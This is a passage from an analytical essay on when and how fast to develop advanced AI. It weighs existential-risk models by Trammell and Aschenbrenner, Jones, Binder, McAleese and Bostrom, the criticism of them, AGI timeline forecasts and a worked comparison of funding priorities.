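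With good policy, faster progress could lower total risk even when *ζ* is above 1, because it would prompt more spending on precautions. With the simulation's values, *ζ* would have to exceed 5 before a brief acceleration raised total risk. But the threshold stays at 1 until society starts to sacrifice consumption for safety, which in the simulation is still 25 years away. The higher threshold also requires that one precaution cover many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new pathogens does, unlike the protective equipment in each laboratory.

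In the last row, faster technological progress leaves the world at the more dangerous level for 75 years instead of 50, because the safety work takes the same time either way. Negotiating treaties, running clinical trials and training inspectors all need calendar time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme example in which safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up everything else reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

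Most real situations combine state risks, which favour speed, with transition risks that get worse when people rush. If *v* is the speed of progress relative to today's, a simple version of the total hazard is

*s*/*v* + *q* × *v*,

where *s* and *q* are the state and transition hazards at today's speed. The total is lowest when *v* = √(*s*/*q*). If *s* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.20, the safest speed is half of today's. If the two numbers are swapped, it is twice today's.

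Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Enthusiasts tend to overlook that a positive rate can still be slower than the present one. *Strategy* (2026), a post on the business blog 2PM, quotes the 2025 version and tells executives to outrun risk. *AI acceleration*, an earlier post in the newsletter Faster, please!, used the 2024 version to argue that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all.

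Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model applies to speeding up every technology and safeguard together. Speeding up AI alone changes the order in which they arrive, so the model doesn't show that this would lower total risk. The two also say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of differential technological development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

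### How much risk the gains could justify

A planner might accept some extra risk because AI would make people richer or healthier. Jones estimated how much in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published the next year as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by *g* a year and brings an extinction risk of *δ* a year. People should keep using it until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = *g*/*δ*.

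Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or 6 times average consumption. If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, people should use AI until they are rich enough for that ratio to reach 10. At *γ* = 1, this takes 40 years and a 55-fold rise in consumption, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. At *γ* = 2, it takes 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. But if *δ* is 2%, the threshold falls to 5, which the current ratio already exceeds, so people should never start. Jones made up both values of *δ*, so these results are useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on it.

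In the model, richer people should also accept less risk. At *γ* = 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth. Someone with half the average consumption should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice the average only 0.8%. If they consider only their own consumption and survival, executives and investors in AI companies should therefore be among the most cautious people.

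In Jones's second model, adopting AI is a single gamble. It is worth taking if the chance of extinction is below

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare if AI succeeds).

The table gives this maximum risk for three kinds of success. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
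| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When *γ* is above 1, the satisfaction people get from consumption has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than fast growth does. Halving mortality justifies far more risk because it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. People can weigh those extra years directly against the years they might lose to extinction, and extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does.

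In Jones's model, with infinite consumption and *γ* = 2, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but oddly raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves mortality. The 91% arises because the model offers only AI now or no AI ever, so rejecting AI denies longer lives to every later generation. If a 20-year delay made AI much safer, nearly all of those generations would still benefit. Jones acknowledges that delay might be better, and Bostrom's and Binder's timing models include the option to delay. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject.

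### Whether the dangerous period will end

The case for speed requires the hazard to eventually fall close to zero. The "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, is the view that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the hypothesis is not well supported.

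In his formulas, the value of the future depends heavily on whether the risk of extinction eventually falls, and how far. Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value, and the risk is 20% per century. If that risk never falls, the future has an expected value of only four centuries. If it drops to 0.1% after two centuries, the expected value is about 641 centuries, but if it drops only to 1%, the figure is about 65. If the drop to 0.1% came after ten centuries instead of two, the expected value would be about 111 centuries, so faster progress through the dangerous period would be very valuable if safety really did lie ahead.

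Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis, according to an online *Summary* of his paper. But he objects that the worst risks probably come from new technology rather than consumption, so there is no strong reason to expect a richer society to reduce them. He was responding to a 2020 draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model answers his objection, because in it technology raises the hazard directly.

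I think it answers only part of the objection. The new model still assumes that *β* is greater than *α*, which means a society can always reduce the danger by spending its gains from technology on safety. A cheap weapon that almost anyone could make might break that assumption. If it did, a society in the model could survive only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

### Dangers that a well-behaved AI could uncover

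Nielsen thinks superintelligence is very likely to find such weapons, which he calls "recipes for ruin". He argues that deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm, so a system that helps people understand biology or physics much faster will also reveal dangerous possibilities much faster, even if it never disobeys anyone. Some will come as a surprise, as in 1954, when the American designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a 6-megaton explosion and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would be inert.

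Nielsen also doesn't expect safeguards on individual systems to last. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but they released the model openly, and he expects others to undo the omission easily. Developers of gene therapies have legitimate reasons to want the missing abilities. He compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches that can't start a dangerous fire. Societies control fire through measures outside the match itself, such as building codes, alarms and fire brigades, and the United States spent more than $300 billion on these in 2014.

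AI could also speed up defence. Nielsen replies that defence often needs coordination across a whole society, which can happen only as fast as institutions act. Experience with vaccines and clean air supports him. His argument is weaker if a few aligned systems do most of the world's research, because they could refuse to pursue or share the most dangerous results. But he expects armies and companies to build less restricted systems anyway. To prevent that, the aligned systems, or the people in charge of them, would need power over everyone else's AI.

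### What AI would have to do to end other risks

EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists seven reasons Shulman gave for expecting existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Some depend only on wealth and ordinary technology, such as protection from natural disasters and local production that can recover after a disruption. Others depend on AI systems preventing people, or other AI systems, from doing certain things. The table gives a rough idea of what it would take to end each danger.

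| Danger | What aligned AI would have to do | Surveillance or power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | Help build defences and reserves | Very little |
| Engineered pandemics | Detect pathogens everywhere, help clean the air and screen DNA orders | Monitoring of laboratories, customers and public spaces |
| Nuclear war | Enforce treaties, even against nuclear states | Enough force to overrule any government |
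| Hostile AI | Find and stop dangerous systems | Access to all large computing centres |
| Weapons not yet invented | Spot dangerous research early and block it | Monitoring of anyone able to do the research |

By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics account for a little over a third of non-AI existential risk, and unforeseen or miscellaneous human-made dangers account for about 60%. An AI that ended pandemics would therefore leave most of that risk in place. Removing the rest would require the broadest surveillance, because nobody knows in advance which research to watch.

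Whoever controlled that surveillance could also use it to make a tyranny permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe. If a worldwide enforcement system removed all of Ord's background risk, about 0.09% a year, but had a 10% chance of producing permanent tyranny, it would have to run for about 117 years to remove as much risk as it created. Shulman's example of a stable policy is AI police enforcing weapons treaties for billions of years, and on that timescale the system looks worth the risk. But a planner who expected to find a safer design within a few decades should wait for it.

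Nielsen hopes for surveillance that also limits the people who run it. One form of encryption could let a DNA supplier check an order against an outside list of dangerous sequences without revealing the order to the list's keeper. Nuclear inspectors could use physical tests that confirm a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. He admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system of this kind. Governments could still begin with cleaner air and DNA screening, which need no worldwide authority, and postpone decisions about policing research.

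## Deciding how long to wait before deploying advanced AI

Delaying a superintelligence makes humanity safer only if the extra safety research removes more risk than the wait adds. In 2021 Damon Binder published a model of this trade-off that uses only three numbers: the background hazard rate, the risk from launching AI today, and how fast safety research reduces that risk.

### Binder's model

Binder counts only one outcome as success. Humanity has to survive until the launch, and the system it launches has to be aligned. If *S* is the chance of surviving the other dangers for *t* years, and *A* is the chance that a system launched in year *t* is aligned, the chance of success is

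*S*(*t*) × *A*(*t*).

Each year of waiting shrinks *S* by a fraction *d*, the background hazard rate. Waiting therefore pays as long as *A* grows by a larger fraction than that, and the best moment to launch is when

(yearly increase in *A*) / *A* = *d*.

To get a date out of this, Binder assumed that AI risk falls exponentially at a rate *r*. If the risk is *p*, then *A* is 1 − *p* and rises by *r* × *p* a year. Putting these into the condition gives *rp*/(1 − *p*) = *d*, which rearranges to

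*p* = *d* / (*r* + *d*).

This is the level of AI risk at which to stop waiting and deploy. It doesn't depend on the starting risk, so a higher starting risk means a longer wait but the same risk at launch. The table uses an *r* of 10% and a starting risk of 20%, so launching today would have an 80% chance of success.

| Non-AI hazard per year | AI risk at launch | Wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
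| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | None | 80% |

The background hazard in the second row is close to Ord's estimate of the non-AI risk. There, the first year of waiting raises the chance of alignment from 80% to about 82%. This proportional gain is more than twenty times the hazard. By year 30, another year of waiting gains only about 0.1%, which the hazard cancels.

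Cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of success by 12 percentage points. About half of that gain comes from having fewer disasters during the original eight years, and the other half from 22 more years of safety research, which the lower hazard makes worth waiting for. Work on preventing pandemics and nuclear war therefore helps with AI even when it doesn't involve AI systems, because it makes waiting less risky.

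Launching too early also reduces the chance of success more than launching too late, at least at the lower hazard of 0.1%. At that hazard, a launch 20 years before the best date succeeds 92% of the time, compared with 95% for a launch 20 years after it.

The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 provides a real date for this calculation. According to Axios, the plan would slow research, force AI laboratories to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. If a system with a 20% risk were ready now, waiting 14 years would give a 94% chance of success at an annual hazard of 0.1%, and 83% at an annual hazard of 1%. At the 1% hazard, waiting 14 years would be slightly worse than waiting eight, but still better than launching immediately.

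Binder's model simplifies by assuming that an aligned system ends every other danger, a misaligned one kills everyone, and all successes are equally good. It also leaves out everything that happens to people before launch except extinction. Oddly, the model implies that if the extinction hazard from other dangers never falls below some minimum, humanity should eventually launch even a very dangerous system, because it would otherwise certainly die out. That is a reason to look for other ways to lower the hazard, which the model doesn't include.

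### Why threatened states accept more risk

A nuclear war could destroy a country without ending humanity, so a government that cares mainly about its own country's survival has a higher *d* than humanity does. If the country faces a 1% yearly chance of destruction, the government will launch after about eight years, when AI risk has fallen to 9%. But if humanity's yearly chance of destruction is only 0.1%, launching then gives humanity a 90% chance of success, compared with 96% after a 30-year wait.

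The government's arithmetic is correct, but it gets most of the protection while people in every other country share the risk that the system is misaligned. Those people have good reason to object, and also to make the government feel safer. On these numbers, a security guarantee or an arms agreement that lowered its *d* to 0.1% would make it willing to wait another 22 years.

Binder noticed that spreading a safety technique could backfire here. If AI risk is 12% and a new technique cuts it to 8%, the threatened government launches at once, at a risk far above the 1% that would be right for humanity. Without the technique, however, the same government would have waited only about three years and then launched at 9%, which is worse. So I think the technique does harm only if something useful would have happened in those three years, such as a peace agreement that made the government more patient.

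### McAleese's comparison of AI with other risks

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) addresses the same choice by adding up risks. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving alignment would take about 50 years.

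McAleese then used Ord's figures for the other risks. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and the other state risks add up to about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than the risk a year of research would remove. If those were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years. But engineered pandemics and other new technologies together carry nearly as much risk this century as AI does, so he concluded that a delay of years or decades would probably still lower total risk, but a delay of centuries probably wouldn't.

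This agrees with Binder's rule, but it depends on AI risk falling at a constant rate. McAleese expected the easy discoveries to run out, but hoped that having more researchers, working on systems closer to advanced AI, would offset this. If it does, and risk keeps falling by one percentage point a year, Binder's rule with Ord's hazard gives a 50-year wait and a 96% chance of success. If progress starts at that rate but slows in proportion to the remaining risk, the best wait is about 123 years and the chance of success is 86%. Nobody can tell in the first few years which of these paths progress is following.

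McAleese knew how uncertain all this was, so he recommended actions that should help however the timing turns out, including alignment research, keeping the peace between great powers, and reducing other existential risks so that a delay would be safer.

### Counting the lives of people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive now, taking what he calls a "person-affecting" perspective. On this view, extinction matters because it would kill eight billion people, not because it would prevent future generations. Ordinary deaths also matter enormously, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might find ways to stop ageing.

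He first compares launching immediately with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any AI risk below 97%. This depends on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

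Few people would want to launch at a risk of 96%, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it. The choice between now and never is too crude, because a year of safety research might make the launch much safer. His timing model therefore lets AI risk fall at a rate *r*, as Binder's does. It is then best to launch when the risk reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and *m*₁ is the chance afterwards, 1/1,400. Since *m*₁ is tiny, this is almost exactly Binder's formula with a person's chance of dying in place of humanity's. That one substitution explains why the two models give such different advice. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months, compared with 30 years in Binder's model at a hazard of 0.1%.

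The table shows how the best wait changes as the model becomes more realistic. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The figures come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Assumption | Wait if AI risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
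| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The best delay is short if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. A long delay makes sense only if research moves at a pace between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

The 2.5% yearly death rate is too high, however. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the world's population. The model's rate is higher because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. It therefore overstates the number of deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. With a yearly rate of 1%, which allows for today's population growing older during the wait, the same formula gives a delay of about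 eight and a half years instead of eight months. The 97% result doesn't change, because it depends only on the average number of years left.

The average also hides large differences between people. The formula puts the acceptable risk at 54% for an 80-year-old with about eight years left, and at 13% for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date is generally earlier for people who are old, sick or poor than for those who are young and comfortable, and argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

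### A short pause after AGI becomes possible

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can study the system directly and use it to help with the research. He therefore splits the wait into the years before such a system exists and a deliberate pause afterwards. In his main scenarios, risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and at 2% a year after that.

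The first 3.6 months of a pause would remove about 30% of the remaining risk, and the first 1.3 years nearly half. After that, waiting achieves much less, so the best pause is usually a few months or a little over a year. Assuming AGI is ten years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20% and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also considers a decision-maker who could speed up the earlier years. In the same scenario with a 20% starting risk, the best choice is to skip all ten years, build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. That result deserves little weight, because the only harm from hurrying in the model is the loss of ten years of safety research. A real developer who compressed ten years of work into one would also test less and provoke competitors, and might lose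 the lead it needed for the pause.

Changes in ordinary death rates alter the best date too. If an anti-ageing drug halved the 2.5% death rate, the best wait under the basic formula would lengthen from eight months to six and a half years. If the death rate doubled, it would be best to launch immediately. The effects are smaller in the version with a pause, because so much of the safety gain comes early. Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall suddenly around the arrival of AGI, since new weapons could spread quickly but new medicines would still need trials.

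The dangers that dominate Binder's model have little effect on the wait here. Adding Ord's 0.09% a year to the 2.5% shortens the eight-month wait by less than four months. For someone who counts only people alive today, a good treatment for ageing would justify a much longer wait than ending the risk of nuclear war would.

### What critics say about Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to the way Bostrom's paper sets aside future generations, even though Bostrom helped found the school of thought that gives them great weight. Bostrom is open about this omission, but Häggström thinks readers still come away with the impression that rushing is wise, while Bostrom can answer any complaint by saying he was only working out what one perspective implies.

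Bostrom replied to readers on LessWrong that this perspective isn't his overall view. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories carry weight in the decision. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the abstract compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition without adding that the comparison fails for anyone who cares whether humanity continues.

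Even a small amount of concern for future generations can make the best wait much longer. One reader suggested letting people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the basic model with a 20% starting risk, this extends the best wait from eight months to nearly 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

*why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the EA Forum, takes the opposite side. It rejects the idea that the possibility of extinction means AI policy can't be judged by ordinary methods, and traces that idea to Bostrom's earlier essay "Astronomical Waste". That essay implied that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Bostrom has therefore supplied the main argument for each side, and the two sides differ mostly over whether people who don't exist yet should count.

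Even people who care only about the living may reject the calculation. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit commented under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours delay while concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel. His answer addresses concern for living relatives but not the wish for humanity to survive. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 to live to 1,000.

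Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Patients agree to surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. Häggström would want a solid majority in favour before anyone launched it. People harmed by waiting haven't agreed to it either. Still, most people see an important difference between failing to cure someone and exposing them to a new danger, and Bostrom treats the two alike in his calculations.

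In a footnote, Bostrom allows readers to interpret AI risk as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, even a launch certain to kill 96% of people would pass the first test if it gave the rest 1,400 more years of life, because average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would consider that good for existing people.

Another commenter asked how likely it is that medicine will extend lives without superintelligence. The paper considers what would happen if it did, but gives no probability. The probability matters because the case for hurrying assumes that people who would die before superintelligence is launched have no other way to live longer.

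### If AI changes the background hazard

Binder's worked example keeps the hazard constant, but AI that falls short of superintelligence could make pathogens easier to build or war more likely. The hazard might therefore be low now and much higher when a system is ready to launch.

The two models can be combined. If a 20% AI risk falls at 10% a year and AGI becomes possible after ten years, the risk by then is 7.4%. Suppose it then falls at the rates Bostrom uses for a pause, with 5% a year in the middle stage. By Binder's rule, the best pause lasts 6.3 years if the hazard is still 0.1% a year, and 1.3 years if AI has raised it to 1%. The first 3.6 months of the pause would be worthwhile unless the hazard exceeded about 6% a year. Bostrom's case for a brief pause at that stage is therefore more robust than his case for hurrying to reach it.

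A planner also has to ask which AI systems cause the extra hazard. If anyone can already download them, holding back a superintelligence won't remove the danger, and each year of delay does more harm. If the hazard would come from models that nobody has released yet, a pause that also covers those models keeps it down. Pausing before such models exist may produce less safety research per month than pausing later, but the world is less dangerous while that research is done.

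AI could also lower the hazard, for example by helping inspectors verify treaties. That would be a reason to use limited systems first and wait longer before deploying the powerful one.

### If nobody controls the date

Both calculations assume a single decision-maker. Bostrom admits that no such person exists and says his results therefore don't imply any particular policy.

One extra term shows how much a competitor matters. If a less careful rival has a chance *c* each year of launching first, and its system carries a risk *u*, the leader should launch when its own risk falls to

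(*d* + *c* × *u*) / (*r* + *d* + *c*).

With no rival, *c* is zero and this becomes Binder's formula. The table keeps the background hazard at 0.1%, the starting risk at 20% and *r* at 10%, and uses an invented figure of 30% for the risk from the rival's system.

| Yearly chance that the rival launches first | Leader's risk at launch | Longest wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
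| 1% | 4% | 17 years | 91% |
| 10% | 15% | 2.6 years | 81% |

Under strong competition, choosing the launch date well is worth only one percentage point more than launching immediately. An agreement that cut the rival's yearly chance from 10% to 1% would be worth ten points. A planner in a race should therefore spend more effort on reducing the rivalry than on finding the ideal date.

Bostrom compares three ways of pausing. A leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new law and ends when a competitor catches up, but current leads last only months. A government could impose a moratorium, but it might last longer than it should or push the work into military programmes. An international ban could prevent that shift, but it needs strict enforcement, and the enforcers might never allow AI to resume or might become oppressive themselves. He sees more promise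 in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle.

He also lists ways that campaigning for a pause could do harm. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people would be less willing to accept one later. If the warnings were ignored and nothing terrible happened at first, those who gave them would lose credibility. These harms are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, and some would apply to almost any safety policy.

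The 2040 proposal includes measures that could raise or lower *c*. More openness from laboratories would make a secret launch harder. Spreading power across more companies and countries would make it harder for one group to seize control, but it could also increase the number of groups able to launch.

### If nobody knows how fast safety improves

No one has measured *r*, and the best wait depends heavily on it. With a background hazard of 0.1% and a starting AI risk of 20%, the best wait is about 79 years if *r* is 1%, with an 84% chance of success, and about nine years if *r* is 50%, with a 99% chance. Doubling *r* from 10% to 20% would shorten the wait from 30 years to 18 and still raise the chance of success, so faster safety research is the only change considered here that should appeal both to people who are willing to wait and to people who want advanced AI soon.

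A constant *r* may also be the wrong assumption. Binder warned that his condition compares only the present moment with the next, so it can miss later improvements. If safety research is now reducing a 20% risk by only 0.3% a year, the rule favours an immediate launch. But if researchers will get much better test systems in five years, waiting for them lowers the chance of surviving until launch by about half a percentage point and could remove most of the AI risk.

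Bostrom's last model replaces the fixed date with a policy of testing. The decision-maker doesn't know whether a new system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each time research cuts the risk by another 20%, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The decision-maker waits longer after repeated failures and launches earlier after repeated passes. This is better than choosing a year now, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

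Such tests can identify a terrible system but not a moderately dangerous one, since a system with a 20% risk still passes 80% of the time. Binder's rule is much more demanding. At a hazard of 0.1%, it calls for a launch when the risk has fallen to about 1%. Getting from 20% to 1% would involve about 13 of Bostrom's tests, but showing with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1% would take around 300 independent passes in a row. A developer couldn't meet that standard with a good test record alone and would need to understand why its system was safe.

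## Dividing effort and preparing for different orders of events

Funders, government offices and research groups have to spend this year's budgets without knowing when advanced AI will arrive or what else will happen first. The right way to divide the money depends heavily on the arrival date, and forecasts published in 2026 differ by more than twenty years.

### Fast and slow forecasts

The best-known slow forecast is a median AGI date of 2050, from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. Under the panel's demanding definition, as given in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026), AI has to do 90% of non-physical work better than a professional in the top tenth, for no more than five times what a person costs.

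At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with one would do better using AI researchers alone than using the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

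These forecasters, from the AI Futures Project, had changed their minds quickly. In April, their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. In August, the project reported little further change, and Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Three months later, the whole group expected the more demanding milestone in 2027.

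Their main reason was an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of reaching that level by November at less than 4%.

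*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why research labour has to more than double in speed to double the pace of AI progress. Since METR found that faster growth in computing didn't cause the speed-up in progress, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. But researchers need experiments to find better algorithms, and AI doesn't supply more chips for those. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up four to nine times, the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra guesses about ten times, because ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, though people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them.

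Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

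Figures from inside other companies look much less dramatic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. After an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks would have suggested tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI.

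Both sets of findings could be right. A researcher who hands over hundreds of 15-minute tasks to AI may work several times faster, but the company still needs the researcher. A superhuman AI researcher would also have to manage long, messy projects, and there is much less evidence that AI can do that.

Forecasters' recent record supports those who expect faster AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow, with superforecasters and the public furthest behind. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to 18. This is a reason to doubt the 2050 median, but most of the forecasts Todd checked were about benchmarks and revenue. People who expected little effect on GDP or employment by now were correct.

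### How timelines change priorities

The table shows how much non-AI risk accumulates over a short or long wait. It uses the yearly rates given earlier, which are 0.8% for great-power war, 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak with more than 100,000 deaths, and 0.09% for existential catastrophe from everything except AI.

| Wait for advanced AI | Great-power war | Large outbreak | Non-AI existential catastrophe |
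|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| 5 years | 4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 30 years | 21% | 9% | 2.7% |

If advanced AI is five years away, there is a 4% chance of a great-power war before it arrives. Preventing one therefore can't do much for AI safety, though it would still save lives. But tension between great powers already affects how governments develop AI, so short timelines favour work on tension and other risk factors. If advanced AI is thirty years away, there is much more time for a war or pandemic to happen first, so reducing those risks themselves becomes more valuable. There is also time for human enhancement, which would come far too late on the fast forecasts.

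A planner who is unsure when advanced AI will arrive should consider the range of possible dates, not just the average. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it is two years away, a 30% chance that it is ten years away and a 30% chance that it is thirty years away. The chance of a great-power war before it arrives is then about 9%. More than two-thirds of that comes from the thirty-year case, so long-term work on preventing war is mostly useful if AI arrives late.

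Slowing AI also leaves more time for other disasters to happen before superintelligence arrives. If governments stopped the development of superintelligence from 2028 to 2040, the chance of a great-power war during those 12 years would be about 9% at the usual rate. People who campaign for a long pause therefore have a particular reason to want wars and pandemics prevented, even if they leave that work to others.

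### Comparing three projects

Suppose a funder has to choose between crisis communication among rival powers, pandemic defences and direct AI safety research. A simple formula for the fall in existential risk from an extra grant is

*R* × *e* × (*X*/*B*) × (1 − *q*)^*L*.

*R* is the size of the risk that the project could reduce. *e* is tractability, the percentage of that risk removed by each 1% added to the field's funding. *X* is the grant and *B* is what the field already receives, so *X*/*B* is larger for a neglected field. The last term is the chance that the project takes effect in time, where *q* is the yearly chance that advanced AI arrives and *L* is the delay in years before the project helps.

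All the inputs below, including the 10% value for *q*, are invented. The risk for pandemic defences includes 1 percentage point of AI risk involving pathogens, plus 0.03% a year from other engineered pandemics over an average wait of ten years.

| | Crisis communication | Pandemic defences | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk it could reduce | 2 points | 1.3 points | 10 points |
| Share removed per 1% more funding | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
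| Current yearly funding | $20 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Delay before it helps | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years |
| Risk removed by an extra $1 million | 18 in a million | 4 in a million | 16 in a million |

For crisis communication, $1 million is 5% of current funding and removes 0.1% of the 2 percentage points, or 20 chances in a million. It has a 90% chance of taking effect before advanced AI arrives, so the expected reduction is 18 chances in a million.

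The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Results are again in chances per million for each extra $1 million.

| Change | Crisis communication | Pandemic defences | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 4 | 16 |
| AI sooner: *q* is 40% | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| AI sooner, and safety research helps within six months | 12 | 1 | 15 |
| AI later: *q* is 3% | 19 | 7 | 19 |
| Crisis communication could reduce only 1 point of risk | 9 | 4 | 16 |
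| Pandemic grant does five times as much per dollar | 18 | 19 | 16 |

The top two projects could easily swap places, because the difference between 18 and 16 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. Nobody has measured how much tension adds to AI risk, so a funder who doubts that link can reasonably put safety research first. If AI advances faster, projects that work sooner become more valuable, and how soon a project works may matter more than its field. In the fast case, a safety project that produces a usable test within six months is worth twice as much as one that takes two years.

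Pandemic defences come last under most assumptions, partly because the field is already well funded. But $1 million spent on getting a DNA screening law passed could do much more than $1 million spread across the whole field, and the last row shows that a fivefold difference would put it first. The comparison also leaves out outbreaks that kill many people without threatening civilisation. A health ministry should weigh those heavily, and might rank pandemic defences first for that reason alone.

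The best use of money also depends on how much there is to spend. If the benefit of another dollar falls in proportion to a field's growth, then after about $2 million has gone to crisis communication, the next dollar does more good in safety research. A funder with $50 million would therefore support both, whichever came first in the table.

### Broad or concentrated effort

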